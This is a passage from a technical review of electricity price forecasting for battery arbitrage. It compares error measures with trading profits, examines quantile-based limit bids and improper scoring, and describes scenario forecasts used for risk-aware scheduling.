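The study also calculated the correlations over a moving window of 365 days. For the one-hour battery, the correlation between MAE and profit weakened from about −0.45 at the start, in 2020, to about −0.06 by 2021. In the last two years it moved between −0.24 and 0.12, so at times the less accurate forecasts earned slightly more. A plausible reason for the weakening in 2021 is that prices had begun to rise steeply, which increased errors in the general price level. These errors raise the MAE without affecting the battery's schedule.

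MHD remained strongly correlated with profit until near the end of the test period, when the size of the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.1 within a year. Maciejowska and colleagues attribute this to solar power, which has lowered midday prices until they are about as low as those at night. Suppose the price is lowest at 1 p.m., at 12 EUR/MWh, but the forecast puts the minimum at 3 a.m., when the actual price is 15 EUR/MWh. The error measured by MHD is ten hours, but the operator pays only 3 EUR/MWh more than necessary.

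Corr-f's correlation with the one-hour battery's profit also weakened from the second half of 2023, falling to 0.26 by the end of 2024. The midday trough probably contributed to this decline too. On a sunny day many midday prices are close together, and a forecast that misorders them has a lower Corr-f even if it correctly identifies a cheap hour and the evening peak. The three-hour battery's profit depends on more of the price curve, and its correlation with Corr-f stayed above 0.62.

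Cov-e remained more strongly correlated with profit. The correlation weakened when prices began to rise in 2021 but then became slightly stronger than it had been at the start, and for the one-hour battery it remained fairly strong. MPD had the strongest correlation, which stayed above 0.90 in absolute value throughout for the one-hour battery.

### MPD is nearly the lost profit itself

The high correlation of MPD is less of a discovery than it looks. Suppose the battery trades in the hours with the lowest and highest forecasts, and the Oracle in those with the lowest and highest real prices. On a given day, let $A$ be the amount by which the operator's selling price falls short of the day's maximum, and $B$ the amount by which the buying price exceeds the minimum. Then

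$$\text{MPD}=A+B,\qquad \text{regret}=0.97A+1.02B.$$

The MPD and the regret differ by 3% at most. In the eight-hour day, they were 10 EUR/MWh and 10.21 EUR. The Oracle's profit is the same for all 192 forecasts, so ranking them by regret gives the same order as ranking them by profit, and the MPD gives almost the same order. The correlation is not exactly −1, mainly because the day's highest price sometimes comes before its lowest. With the three-hour battery, blocks replace single hours, and the MPD and the regret match less closely.

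Maciejowska and colleagues acknowledge that MPD is closely related to lost profit and that it ignores storage losses. A firm choosing a forecast therefore gains little from using MPD instead of simulating the battery. Both require the same forecasts and real prices, and the simulation can include the efficiency and duration of the firm's own battery.

The correlations of Cov-e and Corr-f with profit are more informative, because these measures use all 24 hours and no information about the battery. The correlations support the explanation that profit depends on the shape of the forecast curve. Maciejowska and colleagues see the two measures as candidates for loss functions for training forecasting models.

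### Would very different models give the same answer?

All 192 forecasts come from three related models with nearly the same inputs, and many differ only in how much history they use. If their MAEs are similar, the correlation between MAE and profit will be low even if large differences in MAE affect profit a lot. The forecasts are also far from being 192 independent pieces of evidence.

The eleven models that Lipiecki and Weron tested vary much more, with MAEs in Germany ranging from 12.59 to 21.84 EUR/MWh. The Spearman correlation between MAE and profit from unlimited bids, calculated from the figures given earlier, is −0.87 in Germany, −0.88 in Poland and −0.86 in Spain, compared with −0.17 in the pool of 192.

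The range of the errors explains at least some of this. Five of the eleven models have a German MAE between 14.5 and 16.2 EUR/MWh, and among those the correlation weakens to −0.30. Five models are too few for a precise figure, but a weaker correlation is expected over a narrower range of errors. Lipiecki and Weron's battery can also stay idle when the forecast profit is negative, which makes the size of the errors matter somewhat more. Hirsch and Ziel likewise find that scores and profits broadly agree among very different models.

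Even in this varied group, the most accurate model did not always earn the most profit. In Germany, TabPFN-3 had the lowest MAE, RMSE and CRPS, but TabPFN-TS-3 earned 797 EUR more over five years. The difference is 0.6% of the total profit, so an operator who had chosen by MAE would have lost very little.

Commercial forecasts may be closer to this case than to the pool of 192. *Evaluation of Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasts for Multi-Market Optimization* (Heikkilä, 2026) compares forecasts of Finnish prices from five suppliers. The thesis reports MPD but does not calculate profits. The results below cover October 2025 to the start of February 2026, when the market already had quarter-hour prices.

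| Supplier | MAE | RMSE | Corr-f | MPD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forecast 4 | 14.64 | 24.10 | 0.82 | 22.45 |
| Forecast 3 | 17.02 | 25.89 | 0.79 | 24.68 |
| Forecast 1 | 18.72 | 29.50 | 0.80 | 27.04 |
| Forecast 2 | 19.93 | 30.99 | 0.71 | 33.64 |
| Forecast 5 | 24.00 | 34.33 | 0.66 | 38.94 |

MAE, RMSE and MPD rank the five suppliers in the same order. The preceding year of hourly prices, with four suppliers, also had the same best and worst supplier under MAE and MPD. The other two had almost identical MPDs, 17.62 and 17.63.

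Heikkilä nevertheless concludes that the usual error measures are not sufficient, and results from the most volatile quarter of days give some support for this. On those days in the hourly year, Forecast 3 had a lower MAE than Forecast 4 (30.57 against 32.02 EUR/MWh) but a higher MPD (40.40 against 33.46). Such days matter most to a battery, and they accounted for nearly 60% of Forecast 4's total price deviation.

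### Seven versions of one model in three markets

Serafin and Nitka provide a harder test for error measures because their seven methods all use the same ARX model. The simplest, Win(728), fits the model to the latest 728 days. The most elaborate, ARHNN, fits it only to past days with prices, expected demand and fuel costs similar to the current ones, and averages the forecasts from samples of several sizes.

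The test covers twelve market-years: Germany, Spain and New England, each from 2021 to 2024. ARHNN had the lowest RMSE in all of them except Spain in 2023, but it did not earn the highest total profit in any of the twelve. The method with the lowest RMSE in Spain in 2023 did not earn the most either. Serafin and Nitka conclude that the most accurate forecasts do not produce the best financial results.

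The method with the lowest RMSE did not earn the most in any of the twelve market-years, but this is weaker evidence against RMSE than it may seem. Picking one of the seven methods at random for each market-year would also miss the most profitable one all twelve times with a probability of about 16%. RMSE was much better at identifying the worst method. The method with the highest RMSE also earned the least in eight of the twelve market-years, while random picks would identify the least profitable method fewer than two times on average. In Germany, Win(728) had both the highest RMSE and the lowest profit every year.

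The correlation between RMSE and German profits also depends heavily on whether the pool includes a clearly worse method. It averages −0.49 over the four years with all seven methods, but −0.19 without Win(728), which is very close to the figure for the pool of 192. Serafin and Nitka measured improvements relative to Win(728), which leaves that method out of the comparison, and saw no correlation in Germany.

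Adding up the four years gives a different picture from counting yearly winners.

| Total profit, 2021–2024 | Germany (EUR) | Spain (EUR) | New England (USD) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARHNN, lowest RMSE | 57,918 | 11,250 | 2,938 |
| Most profitable method | 58,282 | 11,707 | 2,938 |
| Win(728), highest RMSE | 55,331 | 9,573 | 2,424 |

In New England, ARHNN earned the most over the four years, although it did not come first in any one year. It earned 0.6% less than the most profitable method in Germany and 3.9% less in Spain. Win(728) earned the least in all three markets.

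A lower RMSE still did not guarantee a higher profit. In Spain in 2023, the variant of ARHNN that always uses the 182 most similar days had a lower RMSE than Win(728), 18.47 compared with 19.27, but it earned 2,312 EUR while Win(728) earned 3,039 EUR. The New England results are based on very few trades because the study set a high threshold for trading. ARHNN made about 105 trades there in four years, and its 74-dollar lead over the next-best method is about what it earned on two or three of them.

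## What happens when quantile forecasts set the bid prices?

A probabilistic forecast lets the operator put price limits on orders instead of accepting whatever price the auction sets. Uniejewski (2024), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, takes these limits from quantiles of the forecast, and several later studies do the same to compare probabilistic forecasts. The limits protect the battery from bad prices, but they also block trades that would have made money. They can even make a false forecast more profitable than an honest one.

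### From quantiles to orders

The strategy has four steps.

1. The operator uses the median forecast to choose the charging hour and the discharging hour.
2. The operator chooses an interval width, which is the central share of the forecast distribution that the limits will enclose.
3. The upper end of the interval in the charging hour becomes the highest price at which the battery buys.
4. The lower end of the interval in the discharging hour becomes the lowest price at which it sells.

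For a width $w$, the buying limit is the $(1+w)/2$ quantile and the selling limit is the $(1-w)/2$ quantile. At a width of 80%, these are the 90% and 10% quantiles.

Suppose the median forecast is 30 EUR/MWh at 3 a.m. and 100 at 8 p.m. The 90% quantile at 3 a.m. is 48, and the 10% quantile at 8 p.m. is 72. The battery operator offers to buy at up to 48 and to sell at 72 or more. If the auction sets prices of 41 and 85, both orders go through at those prices. Since everyone trades at the auction price, a looser limit lets more trades through without changing the price of each trade.

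A wider interval sets looser price limits. If the forecast is correct, each order on its own has a probability of $(1+w)/2$ of going through, where $w$ is the interval's width. This probability is 90% at a width of 80% and 75% at a width of 50%. As the width approaches 100%, the orders behave more like unlimited bids.

If both orders go through, the limits also guarantee a minimum profit, which can be negative. With the 95% efficiencies and 25 EUR cost that Lipiecki and Weron assume, buying at 48 and selling at 72 would lose 7.13 EUR. Marcjasz and co-authors reduced this risk in a 2023 study in which, according to Hirsch and Ziel, the battery bids only if the selling limit is above the buying limit.

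### When the auction accepts only one order

Suppose the price turns out to be 52 EUR/MWh in the hour for buying and 110 EUR/MWh in the hour for selling. The sale goes through, but the purchase does not, because 52 is above the limit of 48. If the battery was empty, the operator has now sold electricity that the battery cannot deliver.

Uniejewski avoids this by keeping the battery half full. The battery can hold 2.5 MWh, must never fall below 0.5 MWh, and trades 1 MWh of stored energy at a time. At the start of a normal day, it has 1 MWh available to sell and room for 1 MWh more. If only the sale goes through, the battery starts the next day with nothing to sell, so the operator adds an order to buy at any price before the next planned sale. If only the purchase goes through, the battery is full, so the operator adds an order to sell at any price before the next planned purchase.

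In the example, the operator receives 99 EUR for the sale at 90% efficiency. If the extra purchase the next day costs 35 EUR/MWh, refilling the battery costs 38.89 EUR, compared with 57.78 EUR at the rejected price of 52 EUR/MWh. The limit helped here, but on another day the replacement could cost more. In a German comparison, *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (2025) also adds one unlimited order on the day after a one-sided trade.

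Uniejewski and Weron's 2021 strategy instead settled the missing trade in the balancing market, where the grid operator prices deviations from the schedule. The profit then depends partly on a price that the day-ahead forecast does not predict.

Lipiecki and Weron avoid one-sided trades with a loop bid, also called a loop block, so the battery can start each day empty and use its whole capacity. At prices of 52 and 110, the operator earns nothing, although the trade would have made 24.76 EUR after losses and costs.

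This simulated loop bid is stricter than the product on the exchange, because each price must meet its own limit, however good the combined cash flow is. Ignoring losses, limits of 48 and 72 imply a minimum price difference of 24 EUR/MWh. The actual difference was 58, so the exchange would have accepted a loop bid with that minimum. Hirsch and Ziel also keep the two separate limits, to stay close to the original strategy.

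### When quantiles choose the hours

O'Connor, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Quantile-based Trading Strategies in Electricity Arbitrage*, use quantiles differently. Their single-trade strategy, TS1, chooses the charging hour $b$ and a later discharging hour $s$ that maximise

$$\eta_{\text{dis}}\,\hat q_s^{\,(1-w)/2}-\frac{\hat q_b^{\,(1+w)/2}}{\eta_{\text{ch}}},$$

where $\hat q_h^{\,\tau}$ is the forecast quantile at level $\tau$ in hour $h$. The operator then sends unlimited bids, so both trades always go through. *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) reuses this strategy with a 1 MWh battery that charges at 98% efficiency and discharges at 80%.

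The rule favours hours with little uncertainty. Suppose the median forecast is 120 EUR/MWh at 7 p.m. and 112 at 8 p.m., but the 10% quantiles are 70 and 90. An operator using medians sells at 7 p.m., while one using an 80% interval sells at 8 p.m. If the distributions are symmetric, the second operator earns 8 EUR/MWh less on average but takes less risk.

According to a 2022 review by Maciejowska and colleagues, the 2021 strategy used the ends of the forecast interval both to choose the hours and to set the price limits.

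O'Connor and colleagues found little benefit in bidding at quantiles other than the median in the Irish day-ahead market. With the TS1 strategy, the choice of quantiles made little difference. With TS3, which can make several trades a day, bids based on the median earned 83% of the profit possible with perfect foresight, averaged over four forecasting models. Bids based on an 80% interval earned only 34%, partly because they led to fewer trades. Other quantiles did help in the balancing market, where prices are much harder to predict, but the best pair earned only 8.5%.

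### What alpha means in each paper

Most of these papers call the strategy's parameter $\alpha$, but they define it differently. The table gives the value that corresponds to an 80% interval.

| Study | What $\alpha$ is | $\alpha$ at 80% width |
|---|---|---:|
| Uniejewski and Weron, 2021 | Width | 80% |
| Uniejewski | Width | 80% |
| Lipiecki and Weron | Width | 80% |
| *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* | One minus the width | 20% |
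| Hirsch and Ziel | Level of the lower quantile | 10% |
| O'Connor and colleagues | Level of the lower quantile | 10% |

A high $\alpha$ therefore means loose limits in Lipiecki and Weron's study and tight ones in Hirsch and Ziel's.

### Do the limits raise profits?

In a test on German and Spanish prices from mid-2017 to 2023, Uniejewski found that setting bid price limits from a 94% prediction interval raised the average profit per MWh traded by up to 3.5% in Spain, compared with bids without price limits. Profit per MWh can rise while total profit falls, and the study does not report total profits or include operating costs.

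The table shows the total five-year profits in EUR that Lipiecki and Weron report for the two TabPFN models with the lowest CRPS in Germany and Poland, and for the DDNN.

| Market and model | CRPS | Unlimited | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Germany: TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 131,919 | 121,026 | 108,730 | 99,013 | 90,787 | 80,768 |
| Germany: TabPFN-TS-3 | 9.33 | 132,716 | 125,903 | 114,705 | 105,989 | 94,907 | 85,416 |
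| Germany: DDNN | 10.70 | 130,434 | 122,825 | 114,197 | 104,520 | 95,842 | 86,123 |
| Poland: TabPFN-3 | 9.61 | 106,685 | 100,529 | 91,496 | 84,145 | 77,208 | 69,392 |
| Poland: TabPFN-TS-3 | 9.64 | 106,060 | 101,408 | 93,955 | 87,706 | 79,513 | 72,513 |
| Poland: DDNN | 10.96 | 104,132 | 98,688 | 93,060 | 87,488 | 80,155 | 73,731 |
| Spain: TabPFN-3 | 8.15 | 64,261 | 59,797 | 54,278 | 49,036 | 44,553 | 39,610 |
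| Spain: TabPFN-TS-3 | 8.35 | 64,595 | 61,242 | 56,637 | 51,716 | 47,183 | 42,150 |
| Spain: DDNN | 9.30 | 63,183 | 59,894 | 56,930 | 53,749 | 49,917 | 46,714 |

In all three markets, all eleven models in the study earned more with unlimited bids than with bids limited by any of the five interval widths. With TabPFN-TS-3 in Germany, the limits reduced profit by 5% at a width of 90% and by 36% at a width of 50%.

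The width also changed which model earned the most. In Germany and Poland, TabPFN-TS-3 earned the most at widths of 70% to 90%, and the DDNN did at 50% and 60%. In Spain, TabPFN-TS-3 led only at 90%. Some of the gaps in profit were tiny, such as 508 EUR over five years at 80% in Germany.

The difference between ranking by CRPS and ranking by profit is clearest for TabPFN-3, which had the lowest CRPS in every market. The DDNN's CRPS was 14% to 17% higher, yet it earned more than TabPFN-3 in 14 of the 15 combinations of market and width, all except Poland at 90%. Across all eleven models in Germany, the rank correlation between CRPS and profit weakened from −0.96 with unlimited bids to −0.75 at a width of 90% and −0.67 at 50%.

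The results for TimesFM-2.5 need caution because it forecasts only nine quantiles, from 10% to 90% in steps of ten. Its profit was exactly the same with a 90% interval as with an 80% interval, and the same with a 70% interval as with a 60% interval. The simulation apparently used the nearest available quantile inside the interval, so at some widths the bids based on TimesFM-2.5 had tighter limits than those based on other models.

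### Does minimising the CRPS give the best bids?

Nitka and Weron ask this question in the title of a 2023 paper on combining forecast distributions. Hirsch and Ziel cite it among the papers in which forecast scores do not match the quality of decisions.

This disagreement is unsurprising because the CRPS covers every part of the distribution in all 24 hours, while the trading strategy uses the medians to choose two hours and then only one more quantile in each. A forecaster can improve the CRPS considerably without improving those two quantiles.

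Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, tested which measure is best for selecting a forecast for this strategy. Each day, they took whichever of nine models for German prices had scored best on a given measure over the previous 30 days and traded on its forecast. They repeated this for several measures and for widths of 50% to 98%.

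At almost every width, picking the model by the share of recent days on which both prices would have met their limits gave a higher profit per MWh than picking it by the more complex average pinball score, which approximates half the CRPS. Uniejewski's half-full battery may partly explain this, because whenever only one of a model's orders is accepted, the operator has to make an extra unlimited trade the next day.

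However, this share is a flawed measure of forecast quality, because a forecaster can get a perfect result by making the intervals so wide that the limits never cause a rejection. Exaggerating the width in this way can also increase profit.

### How a false forecast can earn more

A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the true distribution. Hirsch and Ziel show that profit from the limit-order strategy does not meet this condition. They assume that the auction accepts both orders or neither, so the expected profit is

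$$\text{probability that both orders go through}\times\text{average profit when they do}.$$

Exaggerating the uncertainty loosens the limits, which raises the first factor but lowers the second, because the extra trades have higher buying prices or lower selling prices. The forecaster gains whenever the first effect is larger.

Suppose the prices in the charging and discharging hours are independent and normally distributed, with means of 50 and 100 EUR/MWh and a standard deviation of 10 each. There are no losses or costs. The operator uses a 60% interval, so the limits are the 80% and 20% quantiles. One forecaster reports the true distributions, and another reports the right means but a standard deviation of 20.

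| Orders | Buying limit | Selling limit | Probability of a trade | Average profit per trade | Expected profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Honest forecast | 58.4 | 91.6 | 64% | 57.0 | 36.5 |
| Doubled spread | 66.8 | 83.2 | 91% | 52.0 | 47.3 |
| Unlimited bids | none | none | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The false forecast earns 30% more than the honest one, so profit is not a proper scoring rule.

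The honest forecast earns less because its limits are far too tight for these prices. Under those limits, the battery does not buy at 60 EUR/MWh even though the operator could expect to resell at about 100. The buying limit should depend on the resale price, but the strategy sets it using only the distribution of the buying price.

### When exaggeration stops paying

If both limits lie $k$ standard deviations from their means, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the means, the expected profit is

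$$\Phi(k)^2\,\Delta+2\sigma\,\varphi(k)\,\Phi(k).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation, and $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Loosening the limits raises this profit as long as

$$k-\frac{\varphi(k)}{\Phi(k)}<\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}.$$

Loosening the limits raises profit as long as the buying limit is below the average price of the sales that go through. In the first example, $\Delta/\sigma$ is 5, so greater exaggeration raises profit almost indefinitely.

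The result is different when the price difference is small and prices are volatile. Hirsch and Ziel also simulate mean prices of 90 and 100 EUR/MWh with a standard deviation of 20. The most profitable limits are then about 107 for buying and 83 for selling. With 60% prediction intervals, a forecast that matches the true price distribution gives almost exactly these limits and earns 15.4 EUR on average. Doubling the forecast's spread lowers the profit to 12.8 EUR because the wider limits accept more trades that lose money.

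At a width of 90%, the limits from an honest forecast are too loose and the expected profit is only 12.9 EUR. Reporting half the true standard deviation raises it to 15.4 EUR. So the strategy can favour overconfidence as well as exaggerated uncertainty, depending on the width and the prices.

These cases are constructed, and large differences in forecast quality can still outweigh the effect. In Hirsch and Ziel's German test, the models with the best scores also earned the highest total profits with limit orders, and the forecast made by drawing past days at random earned the least at every width. The danger is greater when models are close in quality but have intervals of different widths.

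### How correlation changes the number of trades

Prices in different hours of the same day tend to rise and fall together. The purchase may fail on an expensive day, and the sale may fail on a cheap one. This positive correlation makes it less likely that both orders fail on the same day, so the failures spread over more days and the battery trades less often.

At a width of 60%, if the forecast is calibrated, the market rejects each order on 20% of days. If the prices are independent, both orders are rejected on 4% of days and at least one on 36%, so the battery trades on 64%. If the prices are perfectly correlated, the two orders are never rejected on the same day, so the battery trades on only 60%. In general, for a width $w$, the probability of a trade falls from $((1+w)/2)^2$ to $w$ as the correlation rises from zero to one.

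The effect on profit can be larger. If prices in the first example are perfectly correlated, the two hours always differ by 50 EUR/MWh. Unlimited bids would earn 50 EUR every day without risk, but the limit orders earn only 30 EUR on average. Hirsch and Ziel also object that the strategy treats each hour separately and so cannot use positive correlation, which should make arbitrage safer. In their German test, the battery also traded less often than it would have with independent prices.

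At a width of 80%, both orders based on a calibrated forecast should meet their limits at least 80% of the time, whatever the correlation. In Germany, the DDNN completed 1,346 trades at that width. If it bid on about 93% of days, as Lipiecki and Weron report for unlimited bids, roughly 79% of its bids succeeded. TabPFN-3 completed fewer trades. This suggests that the DDNN earned more because TabPFN-3's intervals were too narrow in the trading hours, not because the DDNN's were too wide.

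### Does it matter that the forecast is honest?

Lipiecki and Weron acknowledge that these profits are not proper scores and present them as a test of what the forecasts are worth in one application. On this view, a battery owner need not care whether a forecaster reports the true distribution, as long as the resulting bids make money.

This is a reasonable defence for a firm committed to one strategy and one interval width. Such a firm should buy the forecast that earns the most under its own rules. The argument is weaker if the firm can choose the width. In the first example, the false forecast at a width of 60% produces the same limits as the honest forecast at about 91%. The operator could have earned the additional profit with the honest forecast by choosing a wider interval, so the profit is not evidence that the false forecast is better.

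A fairer comparison would use past data to choose the best interval width for each model. *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets* (2026) does something similar for the intraday market, where trading continues after the day-ahead auction. Before each trading day, the operator selects the interval width and stop-loss threshold that would have earned the most over a recent period. A forecaster would then gain little from stretching or shrinking every interval by the same factor, because the choice of width would largely cancel the change.

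Unlimited bids were the most profitable choice over the five years for the models in Lipiecki and Weron's test, and a TabPFN model came first in every market when bids were unlimited. In Germany, the DDNN led at a width of 50%, but an operator who used it at that width would have earned 44,311 EUR less than with the same forecasts and unlimited bids.

Some owners may accept a lower profit to reduce the risk of large losses, and Lipiecki and Weron interpret the width as the trader's appetite for risk. But the battery's risk comes from the difference between the buying and selling prices, and separate limits on each price control it poorly. For example, the buying limit blocks a purchase at 52 EUR/MWh even when the evening price is 110. To manage that risk directly, the operator needs a forecast of how prices in different hours move together.

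## What does a joint forecast of all hours add?

A joint forecast describes the prices of all 24 hours together, usually as a set of scenarios, each a possible path of prices over the day. Unlike 24 separate distributions, it describes how prices in different hours move together. An operator needs this information to calculate how uncertain a trade's profit is, but not to calculate the average profit.

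### How correlation changes the risk

Let $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviations of the prices in the charging and discharging hours, and $\rho$ their correlation. The variance of the profit is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\pi)=\eta_{\text{dis}}^2\sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\eta_{\text{ch}}^2}-2\,\frac{\eta_{\text{dis}}}{\eta_{\text{ch}}}\,\rho\,\sigma_b\sigma_s.$$

The last term has a minus sign because the operator buys in one hour and sells in the other. If the whole day turns out more expensive than expected, the purchase costs more but the sale also brings in more. (Hirsch and Ziel print a plus sign in one version of this formula, but their derivation uses the minus.)

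Suppose the expected profit is 20 EUR, both prices are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 EUR/MWh, and there are no losses.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of profit | Probability of a loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 25.3 EUR | 21% |
| 0.9 | 8.9 EUR | 1.3% |

The separate forecasts for the two hours are the same in both rows, so an operator who has only those forecasts cannot tell a risky trade from a fairly safe one.

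For someone who buys electricity in every hour, correlation between hourly prices increases the risk instead. Grothe, Kächele and Krüger (*From point forecasts to multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, 2022) predicted the daily cost of supplying a typical German business customer in 2016 and 2017. Their 93.33% intervals contained the actual cost on 93.27% of days when they included the correlation between hours, but on only 54.81% when they treated the hours as independent.

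A battery that trades over several hours faces both effects. Suppose it buys equal amounts in four hours and sells equal amounts in four others. Each hour's price has a standard deviation of 20 EUR/MWh, and the correlation between prices is 0.9 within each group of four and 0.5 between the groups. The difference between the average selling price and the average buying price then has a standard deviation of 18.4 EUR/MWh. Assuming independence gives 14.1, which understates the risk. With only one buying hour and one selling hour, the same assumption overstates the risk, giving 28.3 instead of 20.0.

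### Why average profit needs only average prices

For unlimited bids in fixed hours, the expected profit is

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi]=\eta_{\text{dis}}\,\mathbb{E}[P_s]-\frac{\mathbb{E}[P_b]}{\eta_{\text{ch}}}-2C.$$

The correlation between hourly prices does not appear in the expected profit. Beykirch, Janke and Steinke (2022), in *Bidding and Scheduling in Energy Markets*, show that if the operator fixes the traded quantities before the auction, the best schedule for expected profit depends only on the expected prices, however complicated the battery's costs and limits are. Staying idle is one of the possible schedules, so an operator who cares only about average profit can also use expected prices alone to decide whether to trade.

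A joint forecast is useful when the operator wants to limit risk, for example by refusing trades that are too likely to lose money. Beykirch and colleagues find that when a storage operator's bids depend on the auction price, even maximising expected profit requires the full joint distribution.

The loop block shows why. Suppose the exchange executes the trade in the table above only if it makes a profit. The average profit is then 23.1 EUR at a correlation of 0.2 and 20.0 EUR at 0.9. The order avoids the trades that would lose money and keeps the rest, which is worth more when the price difference is harder to predict.

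### From price paths to a schedule

Forecasters can build scenarios from an ordinary point forecast and its past errors. Grothe and colleagues do this with the Schaake shuffle, a method from weather forecasting. They first add the quantiles of past errors to each hour's point forecast, which gives a list of possible prices for that hour. They then use past days to decide which prices to combine into a scenario. If a past day had the sample's lowest midnight error and second-lowest 6 a.m. error, one scenario combines the lowest midnight price with the second-lowest 6 a.m. price.

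Another option is to assume a form for the correlation between hours. *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2026) starts from the average daily price curve of 2024 and adds random deviations whose correlation weakens as the hours get further apart.

With the paths in hand, the operator proceeds in three steps.

1. Calculate the profit of every admissible pair of blocks in every path.
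2. Summarise each pair's profits in one number, such as the mean, the median or a measure of risk.
3. Choose the pair with the best number, or stay idle if that is better.

The table shows seven price paths, in EUR/MWh, that Grothe and colleagues construct for four hours of a day. The two columns added at the end give the profits of a one-hour battery that charges at midnight, has no losses and costs 10 EUR per cycle.

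| Path | 00:00 | 06:00 | 12:00 | 18:00 | Profit, selling at 12:00 | Profit, selling at 18:00 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6.1 | 31.6 | 27.2 | 36.5 | 11.1 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 39.0 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 37.0 | 45.7 | 74.6 | 74.2 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 21.7 | 37.0 | 26.7 | 10.9 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 64.4 | 23.9 | 30.8 |
| 6 | 54.5 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 50.5 | 0.3 | −14.0 |
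| 7 | 44.5 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 43.9 | −3.6 | −10.6 |

Selling at noon has a higher mean profit than selling at 18:00, 10.6 EUR compared with 10.2 EUR. Selling at 18:00 has a higher median profit, 16.7 EUR compared with 10.9 EUR, but loses money in two paths instead of one.

A cautious operator can use the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average profit in the worst share of outcomes. If the profits in $M$ equally likely paths are sorted from lowest to highest, $\pi_{(1)}\le\dots\le\pi_{(M)}$, and the worst share contains $K$ of them, then

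$$\mathrm{CVaR}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_{(k)}.$$

The value at risk (VaR) is $\pi_{(K)}$, the profit at the edge of that worst share. At the 90% level, the worst share is 10%, so with 2,500 paths the CVaR is the average of the 250 lowest profits.

The CVaR over the worst two of the seven paths is −1.65 EUR for selling at noon and −12.30 EUR for selling at 18:00. No other pair does better than −1.65 EUR, and staying idle gives zero, so an operator who maximises CVaR does not trade. The three criteria therefore lead to three different decisions from the same forecast.

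If the operator can split the sale, selling half at 6 a.m. and half at noon makes a profit in all seven paths. The CVaR rises to 1.10 EUR, so the operator trades, for a mean profit of 8.0 EUR.

### Refusing trades that are likely to lose money

Weron and Maciejowska tested scenarios on German and Spanish prices from 2022 to 2024. All their scenarios start from the same kind of ARX model, but they use past data in different ways:

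- **In-sample errors (IS)** fits the model to 364 days and adds each of those days' 24 errors to tomorrow's forecast. These errors tend to be too small because the model was fitted to the same days.
- **Historical simulation (HS)** uses the errors of the latest 182 days, which the model had to forecast without having seen them.
- **Quantile regression machine (QRM)** estimates 99 quantiles for each hour and combines them as if the hours were independent.
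- **Multiple split (MS)** repeatedly divides the year at random into days for fitting and days for measuring errors, then pools the results.
- **MS-ave** averages MS forecasts from four lengths of history, between 84 and 364 days.

Maciejowska and Nitka (2026) developed the multiple split in *Arbitrage in short-term electricity markets* for a renewable producer dividing its sales between the day-ahead and intraday markets. It splits the data at the same days for every variable, which preserves the correlation between errors. All the methods in the list except QRM preserve this correlation because they keep each day's errors together.

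A forecast can be better for each hour's price but worse for the price differences that a battery trades on. In Germany, QRM's 95% intervals for hourly prices were slightly too narrow, containing 93.4% of real prices. Its intervals for battery profit were too wide, containing 97.6% of real profits on average over all 276 pairs of hours, compared with 94.7% for MS-ave. The averaged version of QRM had a slightly lower CRPS than MS-ave for German prices (16.23 compared with 16.42), but its CRPS for profits was 12% higher.

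In the trading test, the operator of a 1 MWh battery chooses the pair of hours with the highest median profit, but stays idle if the forecast probability of a loss reaches a threshold $q$. The table gives the results with an operating cost of 40 EUR per cycle. VaR is the 5% quantile of the actual profits on days with a trade, in EUR. The point forecast comes from the ARX model, and the operator using it stays idle when the predicted profit is negative.

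| Method | Germany: days traded | Capture rate | VaR | Spain: days traded | Capture rate | VaR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Point forecast | 91.9% | 83.0% | −21.77 | 74.7% | 61.4% | −27.88 |
| IS | 82.4% | 83.8% | −16.47 | 56.1% | 64.1% | −21.34 |
| HS | 81.0% | 80.1% | −18.68 | 54.8% | 63.3% | −21.23 |
| QRM | 87.3% | 80.1% | −20.50 | 55.2% | 63.5% | −20.62 |
| MS | 79.7% | 84.3% | −15.11 | 63.0% | 63.4% | −23.32 |
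| MS-ave | 81.2% | 85.5% | −13.82 | 62.9% | 67.0% | −21.42 |
| Oracle | 80.4% | 100% | 4.72 | 57.5% | 100% | 2.40 |

The battery earned the most with MS-ave in both countries, and it made large losses less often than with the point forecast. Over three years, it earned about 1,600 EUR (3%) more than with the point forecast in Germany and 1,400 EUR (9%) more in Spain. Weron and Maciejowska describe this as 2.5% to 5.5% more profit, but those figures are percentage points of the Oracle's profit.

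Without operating costs, the advantage almost disappeared. In Germany, MS-ave captured 90.9% of the Oracle's profit, compared with 90.4% for the point forecast. In Spain it did slightly worse than the point forecast, with 86.7% compared with 87.6%. The battery traded on more than 99% of days with either method, so there was little room for a better estimate of risk to improve the decision of whether to trade.

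The comparison with the point forecast is also biased towards the scenarios, because the study chose each method's threshold $q$ in hindsight but fixed the point forecast's profit threshold at zero. With costs included, the best $q$ for MS-ave was 30% in Germany and 40% in Spain. If the forecasts were accurate and profits roughly symmetric, an operator who cared only about average profit would trade whenever the probability of a loss was below 50%. The lower thresholds probably offset the overestimate that comes from picking the best of 276 pairs. A stricter profit threshold might have given the point forecast part of the same gain, but the study did not test this.

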